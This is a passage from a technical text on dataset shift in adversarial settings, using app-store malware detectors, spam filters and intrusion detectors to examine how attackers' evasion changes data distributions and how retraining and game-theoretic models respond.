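The store would believe that one app in fifty is undetected malware, when the real figure is almost one in four. The result is arguably worse if malware's share stays at 20% while the detection rate falls to 45%. The detector then flags 13% of apps, and the formula gives a malware share of 9.4%. The store would conclude that malware had become about half as common, although its share is unchanged and attackers now get more than half of it past the detector.

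To check the assumption, Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the old apps by w and comparing them with the new ones, feature by feature or with a more general test. If the two sets differ by more than sampling error can explain, something besides the class shares has changed. This check can expose careless evasion. For example, if attackers stop altering an app as soon as it gets past the detector, their apps may cluster just below the threshold, where there used to be few apps of either class.

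The check cannot expose perfect imitation. If attackers make 53% of malware indistinguishable from benign apps in the detector's features and leave the rest unaltered, detection falls to 45%, because the detector still catches 90% of the unaltered malware but flags 5% of the imitations. If 42.5% of apps are malicious, those that still look like malware make up 20% of the store, and everything else looks benign. The inputs then have the same distribution as they would after a real prior shift to 20% malware, so no test on unlabelled inputs can distinguish the two cases.

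Labelling a small random sample can show which kind of shift has occurred. Out of 100 apps, about 20 should be malicious if the prior-shift estimate is right and about 42 if it is wrong, and chance will rarely move either number by more than 10. The sample must come from the whole stream, because among flagged apps alone, 82% are malicious in one case and 87% in the other, a difference that 100 labels would probably miss. The analyst also needs a labelling method that still works on apps that evade the classifier.

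### With some new labels

Once there are labels for a random sample of new apps, the engineer can repeat the old-versus-new test within each class. One domain classifier tries to tell old malware from new malware, and another does the same for benign apps. Comparing labels among apps with similar features shows whether $P(y \mid x)$ has changed. Each comparison can exclude some explanations:

| If there is no change in | the shift cannot be |
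|---|---|
| the inputs as a whole, $P(x)$ | covariate shift or prior shift |
| the class shares, $P(y)$ | prior shift |
| the inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$ | covariate shift or concept shift |
| the labels of similar inputs, $P(y \mid x)$ | prior shift, or concept shift where inputs cause labels |

The table assumes that the classes overlap but do not look identical. If they looked identical, as González and colleagues note, the class shares could change without altering the mix of inputs. If they did not overlap, prior and covariate shift could coincide, as in the first section. Where the table lists no change, there must really be none, and a test on fifty apps that finds no change is weak evidence of that.

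If the malware has changed, it helps to repeat the comparison within each family, since a change in the mix of families can make malware as a whole look different. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) does this by extracting classification rules from older and newer samples of a family and measuring the distance between them. Across six families, 92% of its results on whether a family had changed were correct, but for DCRat 22.5% were wrong. The method requires samples labeled by family and does not detect drift in samples from new families.

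### Splitting the loss

These tests show what has changed but not how much each change hurt the model's performance. Cai and colleagues divide the rise in a model's average loss into parts. The loss can be any measure of error, so the method also works for robust error (one minus robust accuracy).

Write $R_{old}(x)$ and $R_{new}(x)$ for the average loss at x under the old and new labels. We can compare the two only at inputs that occur in both periods, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

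$$s(x) \propto \frac{P_{old}(x)\,P_{new}(x)}{P_{old}(x) + P_{new}(x)}$$

The rise in loss is then the sum of three differences:

$$\underbrace{E_S[R_{old}] - E_{old}[R_{old}]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_{new} - R_{old}]}_{\text{changed labels given inputs}} + \underbrace{E_{new}[R_{new}] - E_S[R_{new}]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

Suppose a store has three groups of apps, and that apps within a group have identical features:

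| | Games | Messaging apps | Apps using a new interface | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| New share | 30% | 40% | 30% | |
| Share in S | 50% | 50% | 0% | |
| Old robust error | 10% | 30% | none seen | 18% |
| New robust error | 10% | 50% | 60% | 41% |

Robust error has risen by 23 points. With the old errors, the average over S is 20%, so 2 points come from messaging apps making up more of the familiar inputs. With the new errors, the average over S is 30%, so 10 points come from changed labels among apps with the same features. The remaining 11 points come mostly from the new interface.

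In practice, apps don't fall into clearly separated groups, so the weights come from a domain classifier, which estimates the probability that each app is old or new. With equal numbers of old and new apps, each old app is weighted by its estimated probability of being new, and each new app by its estimated probability of being old. Apps that could come from either period therefore count most. In this example, a game has a one-in-three chance of being new, a messaging app has an even chance, and an app with the new interface is certainly new and gets no weight.

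The split assumes shared support, and its middle term describes only inputs common enough in both periods to compare. If the domain classifier can separate the periods almost perfectly, only a handful of apps have much weight in the estimate. That could easily happen with malware, since a version number may be enough to date an app. The engineer can get more overlap by applying the split to fewer features or to the detector's score. But using fewer features brings back the problem that Tasche identified, and a change in the mix of apps within a group may then count as a change in their labels.

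Cai and colleagues tested the split on shifts they constructed. They trained an employment model in West Virginia without data on education and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the split correctly attributed much of the drop to a change in the labels given the inputs. When they trained only on people aged 25 or under, the split attributed most of the drop to unfamiliar inputs. When young people were only over-represented, it attributed more of the drop to familiar but hard inputs. They warn that the division between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary, so reading those terms together is safer.

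The decomposition can also condition on the label instead of the features. The outer terms then measure changes in class shares, and the middle term measures changes in the inputs within each class. A malware family that moves towards the decision boundary could therefore appear as an input effect in one decomposition and a within-class effect in the other. Both results would be correct, because one decomposition conditions on the features and the other on the label.

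An average can also hide a problem in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a similar two-way split, looks for subgroups in which either part is large, and then searches for the variables responsible. The user must choose in advance the smallest group and the smallest loss worth finding. An app store could use this method to find a single category of apps where attacks have become much more successful while the overall success rate has barely changed.

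### What has changed in malware

Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, asked whether malware detectors decay because of benign apps, new malware families or changes within old families. They used Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and kept only the five largest of 177 malware families, after checking that this barely changed how detection decayed. They trained a linear classifier on the first six months. For each later month, they also trained an "oracle" that had seen half of that month's apps, and tested both classifiers on the other half. When the oracle does much better, the original classifier is missing something it could have learned from the new data.

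A second oracle's training data included the new malware but not the new benign apps. It did almost as well as the first, so changes in benign apps explained little of the decay. The gap between the oracle and the original classifier widened most sharply in months 25, 31 and 52. The malware that only the oracle detected came from the Airpush family in month 25 and from the Airpush and Dnotua families in months 31 and 52. When Chow and colleagues added later Dnotua samples to the original training data, detection improved significantly.

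This is good evidence that the rise of two families caused most of the decay in this dataset. It does not show that new families usually matter more than changes within old ones. To look for changes within a family, Chow and colleagues train a classifier on only that family's early samples and check whether it still catches the later ones. Any operator with family labels can do the same. Results from one dataset also may not apply to others. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports striking differences in detectors' performance between two Android datasets that cover the same period.

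Changes within a malware family are harder to see from a detector that only separates malware from benign software. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) measured how well changes in a classifier's rules tracked changes in its accuracy. The relationship was more consistent when the classifier distinguished two families than when it distinguished a family from benign files, perhaps because the stable features of benign files mask changes in the malware. Even between families, the correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8.

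*FARM* (2026), a system that sorts malware into families, separates change within known families, which it calls "covariate drift", from the arrival of new families, which it calls "label drift". Neither term identifies the type of shift in the sense used here, because a family's evolution can change $P(y \mid x)$ as well as $P(x)$. The system classified 81.4% of evolved samples from known families correctly and marked about a third of them as drifted.

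In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked instead whether detectors decay because new apps have features that did not exist before. They compared three detectors on about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. One never changed after its first three months of training. The other two retrained every month, but one kept its original 20,000 features while the other reselected its features each time.

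Both retrained detectors stayed accurate, with almost identical F1 scores, while the unchanged one decayed. The total number of distinct features had grown from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still appeared in any app by the end, but those were evidently enough. Results were similar for Windows malware from 2017 and 2018. However, new features began to matter when the detector learned from inaccurate labels.

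Chen and colleagues conclude that decay comes mainly from a change in the distribution over existing features, which they call data-space drift. This is not the same as covariate shift. Retraining would repair either a change in $P(y \mid x)$ or a badly placed boundary, so the experiment does not distinguish the two. The result does make the shared-support problem seem less severe, since an engineer can compare old and new apps on a fixed set of features without losing much of the information that matters for detection.

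*Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) found that roughly 100 features caused most of the decay in a version of Drebin. Some were typical of benign apps and had become more common in malware, while others were typical of malware and had become rarer in it. The paper interprets both trends as attempts to avoid detection. That is plausible, but malware authors who simply adopted a popular new library and dropped an old one would produce the same trends. Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues, in *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection*, also trace the drift to particular groups of features, including new ones and old ones that have become unreliable.

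These malware studies explain losses of ordinary accuracy, but lost robustness may have different causes. Comparing F1 scores would not reveal a family that the detector still catches but with a smaller margin. The oracle method could find such a family if it were slightly modified to attack both classifiers within the same budget and count, for each family, the malware that only the oracle still catches.

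## Why an attack can count as more than one kind of shift

With enough labelled data, an engineer can find out which distributions have changed, but this often doesn't determine which type of shift a deliberate attack is. Even someone who knows exactly what the attackers did to every program can still classify the attack as more than one type, because the type depends on what counts as the input.

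### One attack under several descriptions

Suppose an app store trains its detector on 500 benign and 500 malicious programs, using only two yes-or-no features: whether a program asks for permission to send text messages, and whether it contains a library for displaying conversations. Genuine messaging apps usually have both. Programs that secretly send expensive texts usually have only the permission, so the detector flags any program that has the permission without the library. Attackers respond by adding the library to 300 of their programs, which never use it, and nothing else changes.

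| | Both features | Permission only | Library only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign programs, before and after | 95 | 25 | 190 | 190 |
| Malicious programs before | 5 | 475 | 10 | 10 |
| Malicious programs after | 305 | 175 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of being malicious before | 5% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of being malicious after | 76% | 88% | 5% | 5% |

Previously, 100 programs had both features, and 5 of them were malicious. Now 400 programs have both, and 305 of them are malicious. The detector catches 175 malicious programs, down from 475.

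In feature space, the relation between inputs and labels has changed, which most people would call concept shift. By the definitions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, that is correct if labels cause inputs, since malware still makes up half of all programs and only the features within the malicious class have changed. If inputs cause labels, however, the attack is a mixed shift, because a pure concept shift must leave $P(x)$ unchanged and the share of programs with both features has risen from 10% to 40%.

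In problem space, the input is the whole program. A fraudulent program with an unused library is still fraudulent, and an analyst who read its code would label it malicious in either year. Every program therefore keeps its label, and only the mix of programs the store receives changes, which is covariate shift if inputs cause labels.

The shift disappears if the engineer drops the library feature, because 480 of the 600 programs that request the permission are malicious both before and after the attack.

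There is also no shift if the input is defined as the program before the attackers altered it. Earlier sections calculate robust accuracy this way, counting the alteration as part of the loss. By this definition, the detector has not become less robust either. In the training year, an attacker who could add the library could already have hidden all 475 detected programs, so robust detection was already zero and still is.

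| What counts as the input | If inputs cause labels | If labels cause inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The two features | Mixed shift | Concept shift |
| The whole program | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
| The permission alone | No shift | No shift |
| The program before alteration | No shift | No shift |

Storkey defines two more types of shift that an engineer might apply here. In mixture component shift, the data come from several hidden sources whose proportions change. This fits well, because disguised fraud goes from 0% to 30% of the store's programs. In domain shift, the underlying objects stay the same but a change in measurement makes them look different, as when a camera moves into worse light. This fits less well, because the disguise changes only how some malware looks.

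Covariate shift among programs can become a different kind of shift among features. Tasche also proved that a transformation of the inputs is guaranteed to preserve covariate shift only if it is statistically sufficient, meaning it keeps all the information in the full description that bears on the label. The two features here are not sufficient, because they make a messaging app and a disguised fraud look identical. Sufficiency is a demanding condition for malware, because if the whole program determines the label, sufficient features must determine it too, and a detector using them would have little left to learn.

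### When importance weights fail

The choice of name matters when the engineer uses it to pick a method, such as importance weighting for covariate shift. Calculated from the two features, the weights are 4 for programs with both, 0.4 for those with only the permission, and 1 for the rest.

The detector used to misclassify 5% of the programs in each of the four groups, so the estimated error is 5% however the engineer weights the groups. The true error is now 35%, because the detector misses 325 malicious programs and flags 25 benign ones. The estimate is wrong because $P(y \mid x)$ has changed, even though the weights are correct.

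In problem space, $P(y \mid x)$ has not changed, but the disguised programs violate the support condition, so their weights are undefined. In another chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Steffen Bickel and colleagues consider the extreme case where inputs from the two periods do not overlap at all. The training data then contain no information about the new inputs, and in Bickel and colleagues' model the choice of classifier depends entirely on prior assumptions.

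Most new benign programs were not in the training data either, but a new calculator app could easily have turned up in the training year, and it probably resembles some that did. Nobody had much reason to write a fraudulent program with an unused conversation library until a detector started to treat the missing library as suspicious. Even if the probability of such a program in the training year was tiny instead of zero, the weight would be too large to be of much use.

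So the engineer can calculate the weights only in the space where the assumption is false, not in the one where it is true. The earlier formula for robust risk avoids this problem by weighting the original programs and leaving the alteration in the loss. That works in an experiment, where the researcher has the originals, but an app store usually receives only the altered versions.

### Can an attacker produce any kind of shift?

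Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote that in spam filtering and intrusion detection, an adversary distorts the test data, "thus introducing any possible kind of dataset shift". They are more specific in the paper's conclusion, where they expect attackers to produce mostly shifts that fit none of the pure types, because an attacker may change the test distribution arbitrarily.

Treating an attack as a mixed shift is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought mixed shifts were rare and considered them "impossible to solve", yet they also counted adversarial problems among the most relevant cases of changing data. If both remarks are right, the taxonomy is least useful in the setting where a learned monitor operates.

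The example supports the first remark, although for a slightly different reason. The same attack can count as several kinds of shift at once, depending on how it is described. But knowing that attacks can produce any kind of shift helps an engineer very little, because the engineer still can't infer the type of shift from the presence of an attack, or vice versa.

The word "arbitrarily" is too strong, because the same conclusion also mentions that attackers work under "some constraints". The attackers in the example cannot change anyone else's benign programs, and they cannot give up the permission to send texts without losing their income. A store that knows this can ignore the library and flag every program that requests the permission. It would then catch 480 of the 500 malicious programs both before and after the attack. It would also flag 120 benign programs instead of 25, which may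 well be too many, but the problem is hardly impossible to solve. Mixed shift is insoluble only if nothing limits how the data may change, and in that case old data would be useless whatever the shift was called.

### Starting from the label

One way to avoid the multiplicity of names is to pick one way of splitting the joint distribution and stick to it. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, begin with the class and then ask how attackers change the inputs within it. They introduce a variable A, which is true if someone has manipulated the sample and false otherwise:

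$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y, A{=}\text{true})\,P(A{=}\text{true} \mid y) + P(x \mid y, A{=}\text{false})\,P(A{=}\text{false} \mid y)$$

The designer describes an attack by specifying how the class shares change, what fraction of each class the attackers manipulate, and what they do to the features. Unmanipulated samples keep their old distribution. In the example, the class shares stay the same, the attackers manipulate 60% of malware and no benign programs, and every manipulated program ends up with both features.

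This makes the name of the shift much more stable. An attack on existing malware changes $P(x \mid y)$ for the malicious class, whether x stands for the two features or the whole program, so the right-hand column of the earlier table lists "concept shift" for both. An engineer can therefore see the change by comparing old malware with new malware, but not by comparing benign programs. The model also covers ordinary change, since it lets the distribution of unmanipulated samples vary over time.

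Biggio and colleagues' model also lets attackers change the proportion of samples in each class. In their intrusion-detection example, attackers insert malicious samples into the training data while the test data stay unchanged. So even within this model, "attack" covers more than one type of shift.

The assumption about unmanipulated samples can also fail. In the example, it implies that the detector still catches 95% of the 200 malicious programs that nobody altered, or 190, but it catches only 175. The attackers had no reason to disguise programs that already got past the detector, so the ones they left unaltered are not a random sample. The designer can avoid this problem by counting all malware as manipulated and letting the first term cover whatever the attackers release, altered or not. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* takes this approach in its spam example,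 where attackers can alter any spam email.

That example also shows where the changed distribution comes from. Each email is a list of zeros and ones that record which words it contains, and the filter adds up a weight $w_i$ for each word present. An attacker who may add or disguise at most n words turns the email x into the x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \sum_i w_i x'_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \leq n$$

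The filter's own weights appear in this formula, so the new distribution of spam depends on the filter, and a better survey of emails could not have found it in advance. Biggio and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how many attacks a classifier will face or of what kind. They offer their model for what-if analysis, in which a designer simulates plausible attacks before deploying the classifier. The model gives the designer a consistent way to write down an attack, but someone still has to guess what the attack will be.

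### Planning for the worst case

If the attack is unpredictable, the designer can instead limit what it may do and prepare for the worst outcome within that limit. Amir Globerson and colleagues took this approach in *An Adversarial View of Covariate Shift and a Minimax Approach* (2009), also a chapter in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Their attacker may delete up to K features from every input, which means setting them to zero. The classifier scores an input by the weighted sum w·x, with labels y of 1 and −1, and training minimises

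$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max_{\text{deletions}} \left[\,1 - y_i\, w \cdot x_i^{\text{deleted}}\,\right]_+$$

The bracket is the hinge loss, which is zero if the classifier is right by a large enough margin and grows steadily otherwise. The constant C sets how much errors count relative to the penalty on large weights. There are too many possible deletions to try them all, but the worst one removes the K features that contribute most to the right answer, so the program only has to find the K largest values of $y_i w_j x_{ij}$. A classifier trained this way learns not to depend on just a few features, however informative they are.

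They tested the method on spam, with 4,000 training emails from one inbox and 7,500 test emails from three others. An ordinary linear classifier labeled 77.2% of the test emails correctly, and theirs, with K set to 14, labeled 86.6% correctly. Nobody had deleted anything from the test emails. The result is good evidence that spreading the weight over many words helps when a filter moves to a new inbox, but weaker evidence of how the filter would fare against a spammer.

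The chapter's title calls this covariate shift, which is doubtful. In the chapter's experiments on handwritten digits, the worst deletion removes the pixels that distinguish a 5 from a 3, until the 5 looks as much like a 3 as possible. The digit keeps its label, so an image that used to mean 3 now sometimes means 5. $P(y \mid x)$ has therefore changed for the pixels that the classifier sees, as in the two-feature example.

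The method works whether or not $P(y \mid x)$ has changed, as long as the attack deletes no more than K features. Choosing K is difficult, however. Suppose the store records "lacks the library" as a feature, so that adding the library counts as a deletion, and sets K to 1. The attacker in the model can then delete either the permission or "lacks the library". To catch every fraudulent program after any single deletion, the detector has to flag everything except programs that have only the library. It would therefore flag 310 of the 500 benign programs, compared with 120 if the store knew that attackers need the permission. A limit on the number of features is a poor substitute for knowing which ones an attacker can change. Globerson and colleagues also point out that real spammers add words and change spellings, which their deletion model leaves out.

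Distributionally robust optimisation generalises the idea from deletions to whole distributions. Training looks for the classifier parameters θ with the smallest loss under the worst distribution Q within a distance δ of the training distribution P:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, W_p(P, Q) \leq \delta} \; E_Q[\text{loss}_\theta]$$

The usual choice for W is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort it takes to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability from place to place. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that standard attacks such as FGSM are special cases of attacks defined with this distance. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the effort of changing an input is the largest change to any pixel, and the effort of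 changing its label is infinite.

The subscript p determines how the attacker may distribute movement across inputs. If p is infinite, no input may move further than δ, which is the ordinary attack budget. If p is 2, the limit applies to the root of the average squared move, so an attacker can move some inputs further than δ by moving others less. Take the five malicious apps from the first section, at −0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 2, with the boundary at 0 and δ equal to 1. Under the ordinary budget, the attacker can hide the apps at 0.4 and 0.8. Under the average limit, the attacker can also hide the app at 1.5, because the squared moves of 0.16, 0.64 and 2.25 average 0.61 over the five apps, which is below the limit of δ² = 1. Robust accuracy therefore falls from two in five to one in five.

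This approach solves the problem of missing support. If an attacker moves a program slightly, to a point where no program has been before, its importance weight is undefined, but its Wasserstein distance from the old position is small. The approach also gives a reasonable answer to the objection that attackers do not draw inputs from a fixed distribution. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) compares an attacker who alters single inputs with one who shifts the whole distribution, and both choose after seeing the model. Here Q describes what the attacker chose, so we don't have to assume it existed beforehand.

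It doesn't restore the taxonomy, though. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves that adversarial training is equivalent to a problem of this kind in which no probability moves between labels, so class shares cannot change. A rise in malware's share from 6% to 16%, which is the easiest shift to correct for, is infinitely far away, and so is a decision to start counting adware as malware. Only changes to the inputs within each class remain within the distance, and these can still be covariate, concept or mixed shifts depending on the description.

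The distance also has to be measured from some distribution, and for a monitor that has been running for years, the training distribution may be a bad choice even without an attack. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), a theoretical paper on transformers that learn from examples in their input, centres the set on a nominal test distribution, which may differ from the training one. An app store could centre its set on the distribution of recent apps, if it could get a sample that attackers had not yet altered.

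### Small changes that look large

All of these limits assume that someone has chosen the right space in which to measure a change. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026) show in *What is the Problem Space?* how much can go wrong with that choice. They studied detectors of attempts to guess passwords over a network. Such a detector receives a summary of each connection, with features such as its duration and number of packets, but an attacker controls only the commands on their own machine.

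Verkerken and colleagues collected traffic from a home network with more than 35 active devices. They trained five kinds of classifier to recognise a common password-guessing tool, then changed a single character in the command that starts it, without changing what the tool did. Detection fell from 100% to zero for four of the classifiers and to 49% for the fifth. When they trained on the altered command and tested on the original, three classifiers detected nothing and two still detected everything.

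The setting controls whether the tool makes several guesses per connection or only one, which changes the features that summarize nearly every connection. Some features differed between the two versions by a factor of four or more. The one-character change in problem space had moved the traffic to a part of feature space where the classifiers' training data contained no attacks. Larger changes to the attacker's machine often reduced detection less. On two benchmark datasets, replacing the whole operating system left detection above 75% in all but one case.

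A robustness guarantee for small changes in feature space would not have helped against the altered command, because its features changed too much. The categories of shift are also hard to apply here. Covariate shift requires $P(y \mid x)$ to be the same in training and in use, but if no training traffic had certain features, the training data define no probability for them to compare with the one in use. The engineer could compare 5% with 76% in the app store because the fraudulent programs had features similar to those of benign programs, but there is no earlier figure for traffic unlike anything in the training data.

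The collapse partly reflects narrow training data, since these classifiers had seen only one version of the tool, and a classifier trained on both would presumably catch both. On one benchmark, though, training on every kind of attack in the dataset did not help. One classifier caught 98.6% of the altered attacks after training on the original command alone, but fewer than 0.1% after training on all the attacks.

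Researchers can't easily avoid the problem by imitating such changes in feature space. Verkerken and colleagues tried this by multiplying the packet and byte counts of recorded connections by six and adjusting every feature that depended on them. They tested the result on five classifiers that had been trained on the real version of the traffic and detected it almost perfectly. Two recognised the imitation, and three detected none of it. A study based on the imitated traffic would have wrongly reported a severe weakness in those three. The researchers advise running the altered command on a real machine, recording the traffic where the monitor would capture it, and calculating the features from that recording. They reviewed 316 earlier papers and found none that had clearly tested a detector by changing what attackers do on their own machines.

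## Attackers who respond to the classifier

In the previous section's example, attackers added a conversation library to 300 programs because the detector cleared any program that had one. If the store had flagged every program that asks for the text-message permission, adding the library would not have helped them, and the later programs would have looked like the earlier ones. The choice of detector can therefore determine whether a large shift occurs, even with the same training data and the same attackers.

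Each type of shift is defined by comparing two distributions, so the store can identify the type only once both exist. When attackers choose their inputs after seeing the classifier, the later distribution depends on which classifier the store picks. The store can identify the type of shift afterwards, but if it responds with a new detector, attackers will respond to that one, and the store can't predict how from the earlier type of shift.

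In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) objected that learning methods designed for concept drift let the data change over time, but not in response to the classifier. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* adds that most of them treat drift as a harmless change that an update will fix, whereas attackers intend their changes to do damage and to escape drift detectors. An attacker who changes method in response to the classifier in use is called an adaptive attacker.

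### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues describe a game between a spam filter's designer and a spammer. The filter, like the one in the previous section, adds up evidence from the words in an email. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam email that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added, so it is worth adding up to twenty words. For each email the filter would block, the spammer looks for the changes that get it through and lose the fewest points. If even those changes lose too many points, the spammer sends the original.

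The designer can work out the same changes in advance. If A(x) is the email that the spammer sends in place of x, the probability of seeing a given spam email x′ becomes

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Suppose a certain combination of words occurs in one legitimate email in 1,000 and one unaltered spam email in 10,000. An ordinary filter lets it through. But if that combination is the easiest disguise for one spam email in 100, it becomes about ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and the new filter can block it.

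Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list. With the lowest of their three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the filters missed this many spam emails:

| | Unaltered spam | Words added | Words replaced by synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 94 | 481 | 408 |
| Filter that expects the attack | not tested | 93 | 164 |

The second filter blocked at most one legitimate email. It performed this well partly because the spammer wrongly believed the filter was still the ordinary one, while the filter's designer knew exactly how the spammer would respond.

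When both sides kept adapting, the filter's score alternated between two values. In each round, the spammer adds the words that look most innocent. The next filter is trained on a lot of spam containing those words, so they no longer count as innocent and the spammer drops them. The filter after that is trained on spam without them, so they look innocent again.

Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the classifier perfectly. They studied how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to evade it, and found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers. So an attacker who starts with very little knowledge may still end up in nearly the same position as the perfectly informed attacker that Dalvi and colleagues assume.

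### When the detector comes first

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) assume that the learner commits to a model first. The attacker then sees the model and changes the data, incurring a penalty for doing so. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

Brückner and Scheffer had reasons to reject both worst-case planning and the Nash equilibrium. Worst-case planning assumes that attackers want to harm the learner as much as possible, but a fraudster wants money, and the most profitable attack may not cause the most errors. A Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone, is a safe plan only if there is exactly one, the attacker also plays it, and the attacker knows nothing about the model before acting. The last condition fails when attackers can probe the model by submitting test programs to an app store.

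In their version, the attacker's cost grows with the square of the distance moved. Against a linear classifier with weights w, the best response moves each input from x to x + τw, where the number τ depends on the input and on what the attacker stands to gain. The classifier's weights therefore determine the direction of the shift.

The one-number detector from earlier sections shows what the store gains by thinking ahead. Benign apps follow N(−2, 1), malicious apps follow N(2, 1), both are equally common, and attackers can lower a malicious app's number by up to 1. For unaltered apps the best threshold is 0. A store that expects the attack should choose −0.5:

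| Threshold | Malware caught under attack | Benign apps flagged | Overall accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 90.9% |
| −0.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% |

A store that only retrains on the apps it sees won't stay at the best threshold, −0.5. Starting from a threshold of 0, attackers move all the malware between 0 and 1 to just below 0. Retraining then puts the threshold just under this cluster, attackers move again, and the threshold gradually falls. Once it passes −0.5, the cluster contains fewer malicious apps than there are benign apps in the range above it, so retraining raises the threshold to about 0.5 and lets the cluster through. The next round brings the threshold back to 0 and the cycle repeats, even though the attackers use the same simple method throughout.

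### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, ask when this kind of chase comes to an end. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. Attackers who respond to a detector are a special case. In place of one fixed distribution, the theory has a map D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining on the latest data means

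$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\text{loss}(z; \theta)]$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its deployment returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the resulting data. For a classifier facing attackers, the performatively optimal model is the solution of the Stackelberg game.

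Three numbers decide whether retraining settles:

- ε says how strongly the data respond. If two models differ by a distance r, their distributions differ by at most εr in Wasserstein distance.
- β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change when the model or the data change.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the model's parameters.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the one before. If

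$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

the changes shrink towards zero, and retraining converges to a single stable model. They also show that it can fail to converge if one drops any of the conditions.

A variation on one of their examples illustrates the condition. Let x be 1 if an app asks for the text-message permission and −1 if it does not, and let the detector estimate the probability of malware as ½ + θx. The more weight θ the detector gives the permission, the more attackers avoid it, so the true probability is ½ + (0.2 − kθ)x, where k measures how strongly they react. Each retraining replaces θ with 0.2 − kθ. If k is 0.5 and the weight starts at 0, it moves to 0.2, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.125, and eventually settles at about 0.133. If k is 1, it alternates between 0 and 0.2 indefinitely, even though a stable weight exists at 0.1.

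A stable model can still perform poorly. When k is 0.5, the optimal weight is 0.1, lower than the stable weight of 0.133, because any added weight makes the permission less informative. When the data depend only weakly on the model, the stable and optimal models are close. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative loss.

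The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a remedy that adds a penalty for moving far from the previous model. In the example with k equal to 1, a penalty that halves the change at each retraining takes the weight from 0 straight to the stable value of 0.1.

Performative prediction's weak point is its smoothness assumption, that similar models lead to similar data. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this assumption as the main difference from the other models it surveys, which start from what each person wants. An attacker with two methods uses whichever gets more malware through. When the two are nearly equal, a tiny change to the detector can make every attacker switch, and no finite ε bounds the resulting shift in the data relative to the change in the detector.

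In the simplest case, given by Perdomo and colleagues, the right answer is 1 if the model's prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining therefore alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. Moving the prediction only halfway to the right answer each time makes the swings smaller, but the prediction still ends up alternating between ⅓ and ⅔.

The map D must also stay fixed, so that deploying the same model always leads to the same data. Attackers who learn a new trick violate this condition even if their responses never jump. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory so that the data depend on a network's predictions rather than its parameters. This suits attackers who see only the classifier's verdicts, but the theory still assumes a fixed map.

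### Two methods and an attacker who always switches

Suppose attackers have two methods of disguising malware. A detector trained on one method catches 95% of malware that uses it and 50% of malware that uses the other. A detector trained on both catches 90% of each kind.

| Training data | Method A | Method B | When attackers choose after seeing the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 95% | 50% | 50% |
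| B only | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Each month the store retrains on the previous month's malware, and attackers then switch to the other method. The detector is therefore always trained on the method attackers have just stopped using, and it catches 50% of the malware every month. On last month's data, the detector trained on a single method does better, by 95% to 90%. Any test on recent data would therefore favour it, so the store's mistake is not obvious.

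If the store keeps its old data and trains on both methods, it catches 90% of attacks whichever method attackers use. Training on both is also the solution of the Stackelberg game. Whether it is stable depends on what attackers do when both methods work equally well. Retraining on only the latest month keeps the detector that covers both if half the attackers use each method. If they all happen to use A that month, retraining brings back the detector that misses half of B, and the cycle starts again.

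The type of shift can describe each of these switches, but it does not indicate how to respond. The change from A to B is the same type of shift as the change from B to A, and retraining on the latest data is a standard response to both.

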